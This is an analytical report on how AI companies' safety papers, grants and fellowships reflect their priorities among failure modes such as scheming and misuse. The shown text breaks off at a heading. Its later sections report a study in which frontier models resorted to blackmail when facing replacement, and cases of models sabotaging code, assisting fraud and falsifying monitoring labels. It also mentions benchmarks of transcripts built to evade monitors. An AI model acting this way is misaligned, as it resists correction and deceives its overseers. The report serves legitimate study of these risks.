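Papers seem to solve this problem, because each one has a subject. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024 on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or had a first author who worked there, and put each one in whichever of 11 research areas fitted it best.

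The last column below links each area to the failure modes in this reference. Delaney and colleagues did not make these links, and some are loose.

| Research area | Papers | Failure modes it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Humans cannot check the model's work |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Several, including scheming |
| Robustness | 10 | Misuse, and unintended behaviour in unfamiliar situations |
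| Safety evaluations | 9 | Misuse and loss of control |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Loss of control |
| Honest AI | 3 | Scheming, and ordinary falsehoods |
| Safety by design | 2 | Several |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 | Misuse |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Scheming |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Harm from AI systems interacting |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Scheming and loss of control |

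The largest research area concerns whether humans can judge a model's work, but its size may overstate how much the companies cared about that problem. The area includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from people's ratings of a model's answers. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, and it turned out to make chatbots much more helpful. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to favour this sort of work over more speculative methods such as debate, because its benefits come sooner. Some of the 31 papers would probably exist even if nobody at the three companies worried about supervising systems smarter than people.

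Scheming gets much less attention. Only four of the 80 papers (5 per cent) are in the areas most directly concerned with it, even counting every paper on honest AI. Interpretability might one day expose a hidden goal, but it has many other uses, including building better products. The study has no separate area for agents that exceed their instructions, reward hacking or AI that speeds up its own development, so it can't show how often the companies wrote about them.

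The study classified only one paper from the three companies, over 31 months, as work on model organisms. In biology, a model organism is a simple animal, such as a mouse, that stands in for a human. In AI safety, it is a small model that researchers have deliberately made deceptive, for example, to test whether safety training removes the deception. OpenAI's announcement of Superalignment had promised very similar work, saying the company would train misaligned models on purpose and confirm that its techniques caught the worst cases.

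Delaney and colleagues explain the shortage by how each kind of research affects a company's reputation, its regulatory burden and the usefulness of its products. Research on model organisms does badly on all three. The public may find deliberately deceptive AI alarming, and governments may use the results to justify new rules. A company that has demonstrated a danger in its own models may also be easier to sue for negligence. They note, however, that people at Anthropic pioneered this work and might continue it against the company's interests. If they did, it would be better evidence of concern about scheming than another paper on human feedback.

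Anthropic also stands out in interpretability, one of the few areas where the counts distinguish the three developers. It wrote 12 papers, well over half of the total, which the study gives as 17 in one place and 19 in another. Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the company's own values and history more than ordinary commercial incentives.

The zeros in the table are less reliable. The search missed relevant work by Google DeepMind on groups of AI agents, partly because the titles lacked the right keywords and partly because the first author worked elsewhere. An earlier version of the study omitted other papers because of a bug in its code. With 80 papers in total, missing a few can make an area look neglected when it isn't.

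The zero for control was also out of date within a year, so it did not reflect a settled judgement about control. Control means limiting the damage a model can do even if it is misaligned, for instance by having a weaker but trusted model screen its code. Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would take this up if outsiders showed that it was promising. By 2025 Google DeepMind had made it the second of its two lines of defence against misalignment, and by late 2026 OpenAI was openly relying on containment.

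### A wider count, with different gaps

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader study. It started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by five companies (the three developers plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. A keyword search and then an OpenAI model picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, of which 383 came from the companies. The model then assigned each paper to one of eight categories using its title and abstract.

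Corporate research was increasingly concentrated in two of the categories, alignment and testing. Strauss and colleagues describe work on the safety of AI agents as "notably absent" despite the recent boom in agents. That finding is the most relevant to failures on long tasks, and it is consistent with the lack of papers on multi-agent safety in the smaller study. Both datasets end before the Hugging Face attack, so they show what the companies neglected before the worst incidents but not how the companies reacted to them.

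The wider study is less useful for tracking research on scheming because its alignment category combines work on deception, power-seeking and reward hacking with work that makes models more helpful. A company could replace its papers on deception with the same number on helpfulness, and its alignment total would not change.

Strauss and colleagues also searched by keyword for papers on risks that arise once a model is in use. After adjusting for the share of each paper's authors at a given institution, they found 67 corporate papers on these risks, or 4 per cent of the companies' research on generative AI. Only six concerned behaviour such as persuasion, addictiveness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or reward hacking. That search would miss some work on reward hacking, because researchers also call it "specification gaming" or "reward tampering".

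The two studies differ on what is neglected because they started from different concerns. Delaney and colleagues looked for research that could prevent large-scale accidents and misuse, and left out harms from models already on the market. Strauss and colleagues think companies focus too much on speculative dangers and too little on everyday ones, such as errors in medical advice. They blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk that locates the danger in the model itself. The small number of papers on everyday harms can't show which explanation is right, because a company afraid of lawsuits and a company sincerely preoccupied with human extinction would both publish little on the harm their products do.

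Counting papers gives a very different comparison from counting citations. Google DeepMind had about 15 times as many papers on generative AI as OpenAI (969 against 64, after adjusting for authorship), but only four times as many citations. The citation figure is also uncertain, because the dataset seems to lack one OpenAI paper on human feedback with around 13,000 citations. Adding it would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 by nearly three-quarters.

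### Research that stays inside the company

Companies don't publish all their safety research, and they hold back more on some subjects than on others. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons. A paper on resisting attacks can help attackers, and a technique that makes models both safer and more capable can help competitors. Sometimes researchers just don't want to write a paper. Fewer of these reasons apply to interpretability, which may also help explain why it ranks so high.

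Publication counts can misrank a company's priorities when it keeps a larger share of its work secret on some topics than on others. Suppose a company runs 50 projects on misuse and publishes a tenth of them, and runs 20 on scheming and publishes half. Outsiders would see 5 papers on misuse and 10 on scheming. They would conclude that the company puts scheming first, although it runs two and a half times as many projects on misuse.

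Publication counts probably miss some safety work in practice. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers in their database on moderation and filtering, which are among the main defences against misuse. Yet all three developers give misuse a central place in their safety frameworks and run such defences on products with enormous numbers of users. They are far more likely to be treating this work as confidential engineering than ignoring it. Google DeepMind's researchers have said that most of their own practical safety work doesn't lend itself to papers.

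Publication counts also miss many evaluations. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, and Delaney and colleagues excluded research that a company had shared in a form other than a paper. Developers often report tests for dangerous capabilities in those documents, so a company that moved its test results from papers into longer system cards would appear to be testing less.

Counting one company's papers on one subject over several years avoids some of these problems, but only if the company stays equally willing to publish. Google DeepMind apparently became less willing, as its output of papers on generative AI fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. Strauss and colleagues connect the fall with competition and with the company's new responsibility for the Gemini products. A fall in its papers on deceptive models over the same period could be part of that general decline. The share of its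 papers that are about deception would be a better measure than the number, though it too would mislead if the company had become more secretive about deception than about other subjects.

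## Grants to outside researchers

AI developers also pay universities, nonprofits and students to study AI safety. A call for proposals has to name the problems the money is for, so grants ought to be easier to match to failure modes than headcounts are. But the sums are small, several donors often share the cost, and a donor might not choose the projects it funds.

### The Superalignment Fast Grants

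In December 2023, halfway through the Superalignment team's short existence, OpenAI launched a $10 million grant programme with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million each, according to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs. Applicants didn't need experience in alignment research, because OpenAI wanted to bring new people into the field.

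OpenAI was particularly interested in three research directions: weak-to-strong generalisation, interpretability and scalable oversight.

*Weak-to-strong generalisation* is about what a capable model learns from a supervisor who knows less than it does. Nobody can yet test this with a human supervising a superhuman model, so researchers use two existing models instead. They train a small model on a task and use it to label new examples. They then train a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones, and check whether it does better than the small model.

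Suppose the small model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, and the large one would get 90 per cent if trained on correct answers. If the large model also gets 60 per cent after training on the small model's labels, it has probably copied the mistakes. If it gets 80 per cent, it has recovered 20 of the 30 points, or two-thirds of the gap. This is possible because the large model already contains much of the relevant knowledge, and the labels mainly show which task to do. It can still learn to copy systematic mistakes, because they form a pattern that random ones lack.

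This research addresses the problem that humans cannot check a model's work. It is less useful against scheming, since a scheming model could pass this test like any other. The results could also be too optimistic, because a superhuman model might be very good at predicting its human supervisors' mistakes and could then learn to give answers they would believe instead of true ones.

Scalable oversight addresses the same failure by improving supervision. OpenAI gave the example of a model writing a million lines of complicated code, which human reviewers could not reliably judge without help from other AI systems. Interpretability is more relevant to scheming, and OpenAI asked whether it could lead to an "AI lie detector".

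OpenAI also invited proposals on subjects including honesty, adversarial robustness and chain-of-thought faithfulness, which is whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it really reached its answer. Honesty and faithfulness both bear on scheming, and faithful reasoning would also help expose reward hacking. Adversarial robustness is mainly a defence against misuse. OpenAI did not list bioweapons or AI that speeds up its own development, which were outside the Superalignment team's remit.

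### Who paid and who received the money

OpenAI did not say how it and Schmidt split the $10 million. The only public figure seems to come from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who wrote under *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, but gave no source. Aschenbrenner (2023), a member of the team that launched the programme, thanked Schmidt for his support in a short note, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, but did not give a sum. If the comment is right, OpenAI paid at most $5 million.

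Schmidt's involvement makes the grants harder to interpret. He also contributed to the AI Safety Fund, described below, and Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit he founded with his wife Wendy, has awarded over $10 million to 27 safety projects. He might have funded similar research without OpenAI, so the Fast Grants may reflect his priorities as much as the company's.

OpenAI funded 50 of 2,700 applicants, according to *Research Highlight*, a profile of Zhiyuan Li by the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. Li and Sanjeev Arora of Princeton won a grant to study weak-to-strong generalisation. If the programme spent its whole $10 million budget on those 50 applicants, the average award was $200,000. A single award of $2 million would have used a fifth of the budget.

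Yu Meng of the University of Virginia received $200,000. Part of his project asks how training should change as human knowledge grows, so that models don't become outdated and unreliable, according to UVA Engineering's *UVA professor receives OpenAI grant to inform next-generation AI systems*. Another part compares training data from humans with data made by AI. The second part is close to OpenAI's worry about supervising advanced models, but the first looks more like ordinary reliability research, so the programme's title is an imperfect guide to what it funded.

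Universities were still announcing OpenAI grants after the company closed its Superalignment team in May 2024. Li and Arora received theirs in April, but Virginia announced Meng's in September, and Oxford's Department of Engineering Science announced another in November (*Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research*, 2024). Universities often announce grants late, so OpenAI may have committed all this money before May. If so, the later announcements show only that OpenAI didn't cancel the awards, which is weaker evidence than a new decision to fund the work would be.

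No public record shows the full list of recipients, the size of each award or whether OpenAI paid out the whole $10 million. There is also no public record of a second round of grants, or of whether OpenAI used the results.

### Funds that choose the projects themselves

OpenAI's best-documented later gift is to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. OpenAI pledged $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) on 19 February 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026). This was about a fifth of the fund's new total of £27 million. Anthropic was one of the original backers, but the amount it gave is not public.

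More than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed for the first round of grants. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute shortlisted 101 proposals, helped the applicants improve their plans, and funded 60 after review by experts and a moderation board. One grant went to LawZero, the nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to build an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and two Stanford researchers are trying to make the outcome of training more predictable.

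OpenAI had no part in choosing these projects. Applications closed on 10 September 2025, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*, five months before the company joined. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's money does not influence the selection process and only lets the institute fund more of the proposals it has already vetted. If the whole £27 million goes to the 60 projects, they get £450,000 each on average, and OpenAI's contribution pays for about 12 of them.

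The mix of projects is therefore almost no evidence of which failure OpenAI fears most. Suppose a third of them were about deception. The institute would have chosen the same projects if OpenAI feared bioweapons most, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

OpenAI chose to give $7.5 million to the Alignment Project. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* limits the fund to risks from misaligned systems. Projects must help either to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, or to design systems that don't attempt them. OpenAI could have given the money to a biosecurity fund instead, so the gift is some evidence that it takes misalignment seriously. The gift doesn't show that OpenAI puts misalignment above misuse, because a donor can support several funds.

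The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with over $10 million. The money came from the four companies and from philanthropists including Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, according to Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023), but there is no public breakdown of how much each gave.

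In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced more than $5 million in grants to 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals. Judging by the titles in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, at least six of the projects are about biological, cyber or other large-scale threats, and two are about groups of interacting AI systems. Only one is plainly about scheming, Apollo Research's project to build monitors that look for it in AI agents without needing access to the models' internals.

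Anthropic and OpenAI support both the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. Someone who looked at only one fund's projects would conclude that both companies put misuse first if it was the AI Safety Fund, or misalignment first if it was the Alignment Project.

The AI Safety Fund is also less independent than it was. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The forum, which the corporate donors founded, then took over. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. Its choice of bottlenecks may reveal something about what the companies want collectively, but not how any one of them ranks the risks.

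### The OpenAI Foundation's grants

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, has far more money to give away. Its stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave about $41 million in grants in 2025.

Almost none of that can have gone to alignment research. In December 2025 the Foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 American community organisations, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. It later added $9.5 million, mostly for health projects, including one that helps patients get medical bills forgiven. On 1 October 2026 it announced another $50 million for 163 nonprofits working on community services, the arts and local journalism. These grants may do a lot of good, but none is aimed at the failure modes discussed here.

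The Foundation's AI Resilience programme is more relevant. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* listed its subjects as AI's effects on young people, biosecurity and AI model safety. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who moved to the Foundation to run the programme, later added cybersecurity. He wrote that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants.

In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba also describes a change in priorities. OpenAI's early team believed that making AI benefit society depended mainly on solving technical alignment. He still calls alignment critical, but now considers it "only one part of the puzzle". His description of model safety covers models that break out, deceive people or pursue goals their designers did not intend, which includes scheming and loss of control. The programme covers model safety, bioweapons and hacking without ranking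 them.

Zaremba says the Foundation chose subjects with large, near-term risks where it could make an immediate difference. These criteria favour tractable problems over scheming, regardless of which worries the Foundation more.

If the $130 million were divided equally among the four subjects, model safety would get $32.5 million, more than four times what OpenAI gave the Alignment Project. But the Foundation had not published the actual division when it announced the community grants in October. The AI Resilience link on its home page still led to Zaremba's essay, which names no recipients. By December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. That total also covers other causes, such as medicine, so it doesn't show how the $130 million was divided.

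### Other grants in 2026

OpenAI launched a Safety Fellowship for outside researchers in spring 2026. *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (THE Journal, 2026) lists "agentic oversight" and "high-severity misuse domains" among the fellowship's priorities. OpenAI set these priorities itself, so they are better evidence of its concerns than the Alignment Project's list of grantees. They also differ from those of the earlier Fast Grants, which were all about superhuman systems.

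Google and Google DeepMind run student and fellowship programmes that include some safety research, but don't always call it alignment. Comparing AI developers by grants with "alignment" in the title would therefore understate Google DeepMind's contribution.

Other OpenAI grants deal with AI's effects on society. In August the company gave $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models, to 14 policy projects. Some study jobs and benefits (Chalfant, 2026, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*). Another, at Yonsei University in South Korea, will use AI to analyse how well the National Assembly oversees the government (The Korea Times, 2026, *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research*). In November OpenAI pledged $2 million for research on AI and children.

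In October OpenAI and Anthropic each committed $5 million to help mathematicians adapt to AI. The Simons Foundation, which supports mathematics and basic science, will award the money, according to NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026). These gifts are a useful comparison for safety grants because they don't address any failure mode. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project only one and a half times as much as it committed to mathematics, a field whose goodwill it wanted. A gift of a few million dollars from a company this size is therefore weak evidence that the company is worried about a risk.

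### How large the grants are

| Programme | Date | Total | Developer's own share | Who chooses the projects | Failure modes named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | October 2023 | Over $10 million | Not public | Meridian Institute, then Frontier Model Forum | Mostly misuse in the 2025 round, with one project on scheming |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | December 2023 | $10 million | OpenAI: not public, perhaps half or less | OpenAI | Humans unable to check a model's work, scheming |
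| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £27 million | OpenAI: £5.6 million; Anthropic: not public | UK AISI | Misalignment |
| People-First AI Fund | 2025 and 2026 | $100 million | OpenAI Foundation: all | OpenAI Foundation | None |
| AI Resilience | 2026 | Over $130 million | OpenAI Foundation: all | OpenAI Foundation | Misuse, misalignment, harm to young people |
| OpenAI policy projects | August 2026 | $1 million, plus credits | OpenAI: all | OpenAI | Mostly economic and social disruption |
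| Mathematics initiative | October 2026 | $15 million | OpenAI and Anthropic: $5 million each | Simons Foundation | None |

OpenAI's revenue in 2023 was about $2 billion, according to Friar's figures. OpenAI spent 0.5 per cent of that on the $10 million Fast Grants if it paid for everything, or 0.25 per cent if it paid half. Five months earlier, it had promised a fifth of its compute to the same problem. That share of its compute corresponded to about $400 million in annual revenue, 40 times the full amount of the grants.

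The 2026 gift of $7.5 million was a much smaller share of OpenAI's revenue. That revenue rose by about half in the third quarter, to $10 billion, and the company's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Revenue for the second and third quarters was therefore around $16.7 billion, and the gift was 0.045 per cent of that. OpenAI spent the same amount about every 48 minutes in the third quarter. Anthropic's $5 million for mathematics was about 0.015 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, but the same calculation can't be done for its gift to the Alignment Project.

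Philanthropists spend more on this work than the companies are known to. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. That grant is about as large as the whole Alignment Project. Such support may be one reason the companies give so little.

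In September 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion to countering misuse by helping operators of water systems, power grids and other essential services defend themselves against AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*. This is about 133 times its gift to the Alignment Project, but it consists of subsidised access to OpenAI's own tools, training and technical support. If these cost OpenAI only a tenth of their stated value to provide, it is still spending $100 million, or 13 times the gift. It may also gain long-term customers, which the Alignment Project cannot offer it.

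### Two readings of a grant

A company may fund outside research on a safety problem because it fears that problem most and its own staff can't solve it alone, or because it would rather not assign its own staff to it. A $5 million grant could reflect either motive, so an observer needs other facts to tell which applies.

The work of the company's own staff is the most useful of these. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company that values research on scheming has a 0.7 chance of expanding its own scheming team, and a company that wants to leave the work to others has a 0.2 chance. If both are equally likely to give the grant, the grant has a likelihood ratio of 1, while an expanding team has a ratio of 3.5.

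On this test, the Fast Grants began as an extension of work that OpenAI, or at least some people there, valued. The company had its own team working on the same problems, and both of the team's leaders helped with the announcement. But Kahn's sources said that executives were turning down the team's requests for compute in the same period. A few million dollars, some of it from Schmidt, may have been easier to get than compute. The grants are therefore better evidence of the team's priorities than of the company's.

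When OpenAI closed the team, outside researchers were still using OpenAI grants to work on the problems the team had studied. There is no sign that OpenAI offered a second round of grants, which it probably would have done if it had planned to leave the work to outsiders.

OpenAI explains its 2026 gift as a division of labour. Its own researchers do work that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, while outsiders explore theoretical ideas for which AI companies "do not retain a comparative advantage". The Alignment Project's mathematicians and economists fit the outsiders' role well. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but a company that thought theoretical work unimportant and wanted to support it cheaply could give the same one.

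What OpenAI does with the results should show whether it values the research. A company that did would try promising methods on its own models, which outsiders usually can't do, and would assign engineers to the job. It would also be more likely to fund further rounds of grants after the publicity had faded. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* publicized OpenAI's pledge as news from an international AI summit.

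Donors could also make their priorities clearer by earmarking money. If OpenAI gave the institute $7.5 million and asked it to spend $5 million on scheming, the split would show how OpenAI ranked the problem, and the institute could still choose the best projects independently. But OpenAI says it wants outsiders to pursue ideas that may not fit any one organisation's plans, and they are more likely to do so if the donor doesn't choose the subject.

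## Anthropic's alignment science teams and its fellows program

Anthropic pays outsiders to do safety research through a fellowship and gifts to independent funds. The fellowship is easier to link to failure modes than the gifts because Anthropic's own researchers propose the projects. These researchers work in several groups, whose subjects show how the company divides up safety research.

### The research groups

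In July 2026 the teams on Anthropic's *Research* page were Alignment, Interpretability, the Frontier Red Team, Societal Impacts and Economic Research. The Alignment team deals most directly with misalignment. By late November Anthropic described two branches of the team's work. One trains Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest, and works out what character it should have. The other tests whether models stay honest and harmless in a wide range of situations. The testing is better evidence of concern about misalignment, because a company that only wanted to sell a pleasant chatbot would still do much of the training.

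Anthropic's January 2026 job advertisement, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, divides the Alignment team's research into seven topics, which are the first seven rows of the table below. The last column is an interpretation, not Anthropic's labelling.

| Topic or team | What it does | Failure mode it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Keeps models helpful and honest as they surpass people | Humans cannot check the model's work |
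| AI control | Keeps models safe in unfamiliar or adversarial situations | Scheming and loss of control |
| Alignment stress-testing | Builds model organisms of misalignment | Scheming and other misalignment |
| Automated alignment research | Builds AI systems that do alignment research | Safety research falling behind AI that speeds up its own development |
| Alignment assessments | Examines models before release | Misalignment of any kind |
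| Safeguards research | Defends models against attacks and detects risks | Misuse, and some misalignment |
| Model welfare | Asks whether models have interests that matter morally | None |
| Interpretability | Studies models' internal workings | Several, including scheming |
| Frontier Red Team | Studies what models can do in cybersecurity, biology and autonomous action | Misuse and loss of control |

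Fast AI Jobs' *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), a 30 June copy of the advertisement, lists the same seven topics. OpenAI's safety teams changed much more that year. But companies often repost old advertisements without editing them, so the unchanged list is only weak evidence of stable priorities.

Some teams are hard to classify by the kind of failure they work on. Anthropic set up its Safeguards Research Team in February 2025 to work on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) and on monitoring for both misuse and misalignment. An outsider who counted its ten original members as misuse staff would have been partly wrong.

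Anthropic's vacancies suggest a different emphasis from its research topics. In April 2026, its *Join our team* page listed about 25 openings for safeguards work and two for Alignment Science. Much of the safeguards work was on particular kinds of misuse, such as chemical weapons, fraud and cyberattacks. This ratio overstates the difference in emphasis, because one research advertisement can lead to many hires. Enforcing rules against misuse also takes more staff as Claude gains users, whereas research on scheming doesn't.

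### How a fellowship works

Fellows work full-time for four months on an empirical question. According to Anthropic, its mentors "pitch" project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and shapes it with the mentor. The range of topics therefore reflects what Anthropic's researchers want to know, though the fellows decide which pitches become projects. Applicants don't need a doctorate, published papers or experience in machine learning.

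In January 2026 Anthropic was offering fellows a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for compute. It expected them to produce something public, such as a paper, and to work mostly with open-source models and public interfaces rather than its internal systems.

At those rates a fellow costs about $127,000, of which $60,000 is compute. Two hundred fellows would cost around $25 million, ignoring the mentors' time and any differences in what earlier fellows received. That is more than three times OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project, but less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Anthropic spread the cost over nearly two years. The mentors' time may be the bigger sacrifice, because mentoring takes them away from their own projects. The potential mentors included Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI.

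### From a pilot to five tracks

Anthropic announced the fellows program in December 2024 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. It gave adversarial robustness, tests for dangerous capabilities, and scalable oversight as examples of research areas. By late 2026 more than 200 fellows had taken part, and the areas were scalable oversight, adversarial robustness and AI control, model organisms, interpretability, AI security, and model welfare.

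The list of subjects grew less than this suggests, because Anthropic's footnotes to the pilot announcement had already cited work on model organisms, interpretability and the moral status of AI systems as representative of the projects it had in mind. Security is the clearest addition, and by January 2026 it had its own posting and mentors. The list no longer names tests for dangerous capabilities, though some of the security projects involve much the same testing.

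The pilot fellowship lasted six months. Anthropic then ran fellowships of about two months that could be extended by four, according to a copy of the advertisement on The Rundown AI. Current fellowships last four months. A two-month project with an optional extension favours questions that give an early result.

In 2026 Anthropic extended the programme beyond safety. By September it had five tracks, according to USC Viterbi (2026), an engineering school: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. According to Built In Toronto's *Anthropic Fellows Program, Reinforcement Learning*, fellows in the reinforcement learning track might build training environments that make Claude more capable in their own field, or environments for safety-related tasks. Work in the systems track includes simulating AI chip workloads.

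Anthropic calls some of these projects "capabilities-focused". It supports those fellows directly, while Constellation, an outside organisation, helps support fellows working on safety and security. The requirements also broadened. In January Anthropic wanted safety fellows who were "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks", and by July it asked fellows in every track to care about making AI "safe and beneficial for society as a whole".

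The new tracks make the number of fellows a worse measure of safety work. A fellow who helps Claude persist at long tasks may add to the problems that a safety fellow is studying. Anthropic doesn't say whether its total of 200 includes these tracks or how many fellows are in each. If 50 of the 200 worked on capabilities, 150 would be working on safety and security. The new tracks matter less when judging the program by its papers, because readers can see what each one is about.

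Anthropic said in July that it planned to separate the applications for the two kinds of work. By October the reinforcement learning and systems tracks shared their own posting, a copy of which is preserved in WFH.team's *Anthropic Fellows Program, ML Systems & Reinforcement Learning*. Publishing separate totals for each kind of work as well would fix most of the problem.

### Why the success rates fell

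In January 2026 Anthropic said that over 80 per cent of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers and over 40 per cent had received a full-time offer. It later reported that, of more than 200 fellows, over 65 per cent had published work and over 35 per cent had joined the company. Anthropic hasn't explained the change, but the two sets of figures don't measure quite the same things.

The 80 per cent figure probably came from a single cohort, since Anthropic attributes it to "one of our earlier cohorts" in the 2026 advertisements for the reinforcement learning track. The newest fellows have also had less time to publish. If about a fifth of all fellows were too recent to have published anything and the rest matched the early 80 per cent, the overall rate would be about 65 per cent without any fall in productivity.

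The hiring figures differ because not every fellow who receives an offer accepts it. If 40 per cent of fellows got offers and seven in eight of those accepted, 35 per cent would join. Offer rates also varied between cohorts, from 25 to 50 per cent according to the later advertisements. Still, the published percentages don't rule out that the average fellow became less successful as the programme grew from a dozen people to hundreds, or that newer projects were harder to publish.

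### What the listed papers are about

Anthropic names nine pieces of work on its current programme page, and two more studies credit the programme. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduces an agent that repairs faults such as sycophancy, political bias and weakness to jailbreaks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tests whether Claude can do alignment research itself.

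Each of the 11 appears in one row of the table, based on its short description. Work on unintended goals or traits counts as general misalignment unless it is about evading overseers, in which case it counts as scheming. Work that applies to many failures counts as "several".

| Failure mode | Works | Count |
|---|---|---|
| General misalignment | Agentic misalignment, subliminal learning, Petri (a tool that audits models' behaviour), model spec midtraining (teaching a model its intended values before alignment training) | 4 |
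| Misuse | AI agents that exploit flaws in blockchain contracts, rapid response to jailbreaks | 2 |
| Scheming | SLEIGHT-Bench (transcripts designed to slip past AI monitors) | 1 |
| Several | Open-source circuits (an interpretability tool), A3, automated researchers | 3 |
| Not described | TASTE | 1 |

Five of the 11 works concern misalignment, including scheming, and two concern misuse, a difference too small to mean much. Anthropic chose nine of the works to attract applicants, and at least 130 fellows have published. None of the 11 is mainly about humans being unable to check a model's work, even though Anthropic lists scalable oversight first among its research areas.

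The same tilt is stronger in a larger sample, the 19 articles by staff and fellows that Anthropic published on its Alignment Science Blog from January to July 2026. Only two were mainly about misuse. One described a way to isolate dual-use knowledge inside a model so that developers could switch it off, and the other tested ways to sabotage the classifiers that screen out dangerous requests. But the Frontier Red Team publishes its work on cyberattacks and bioweapons on its own blog, so the alignment blog was likely to have few articles on misuse anyway.

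Anthropic's use of the research is better evidence of its priorities than the number of papers. The rapid response method uses a handful of observed attacks to block whole classes of jailbreak, and Anthropic says it became a key part of the safeguards for releasing models at the third of its safety levels. Adding the method to its products took engineering time that Anthropic could have spent on other things. Anthropic credits the method to a fellow but published it in November 2024, a month before announcing the programme, so the work probably began as one of the collaborations that led to the programme.

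### Agentic misalignment

For the study of agentic misalignment, fellows put 16 frontier models from several developers into simulated companies, where the models could send emails on their own and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict over their goals, models from different developers behaved harmfully, including by resorting to blackmail.

A model that blackmails someone to avoid being replaced is misaligned and is resisting human control. It isn't necessarily scheming, because it could make the threat openly and have no goal that lasts beyond the scenario. The fellows were stress-testing the models, so how often the models resorted to blackmail in the simulations is a poor guide to how often a model would try it in a real office.

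In a remark reposted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, a member of Anthropic's alignment science team said the point of the work was to have something to describe to policymakers, with "results that are visceral enough to land with people". This suggests real concern about misalignment, since the team wanted people who had never thought about the risk to take it seriously. It also means that the subject's prominence partly reflects how good a story it makes. Reward hacking in a training run could be just as important to the same researchers but much harder to explain to policymakers.

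The study could also have embarrassed Anthropic, a risk that Delaney and colleagues expected to deter companies from such work. The harm was probably smaller than it first looks, because testing competitors' models at the same time would have reduced the embarrassment, and a company that wants regulation may welcome some alarm.

Anthropic kept working on the problem afterwards. In May 2026 it published research on how well safety training against agentic misalignment carries over to new situations, and reported that it had reduced the behaviour. In July it described four newer cases, in which frontier models from multiple developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified the labels used for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. The additional year of work is some evidence that Anthropic wanted more than one memorable result for policymakers.

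### Subliminal learning

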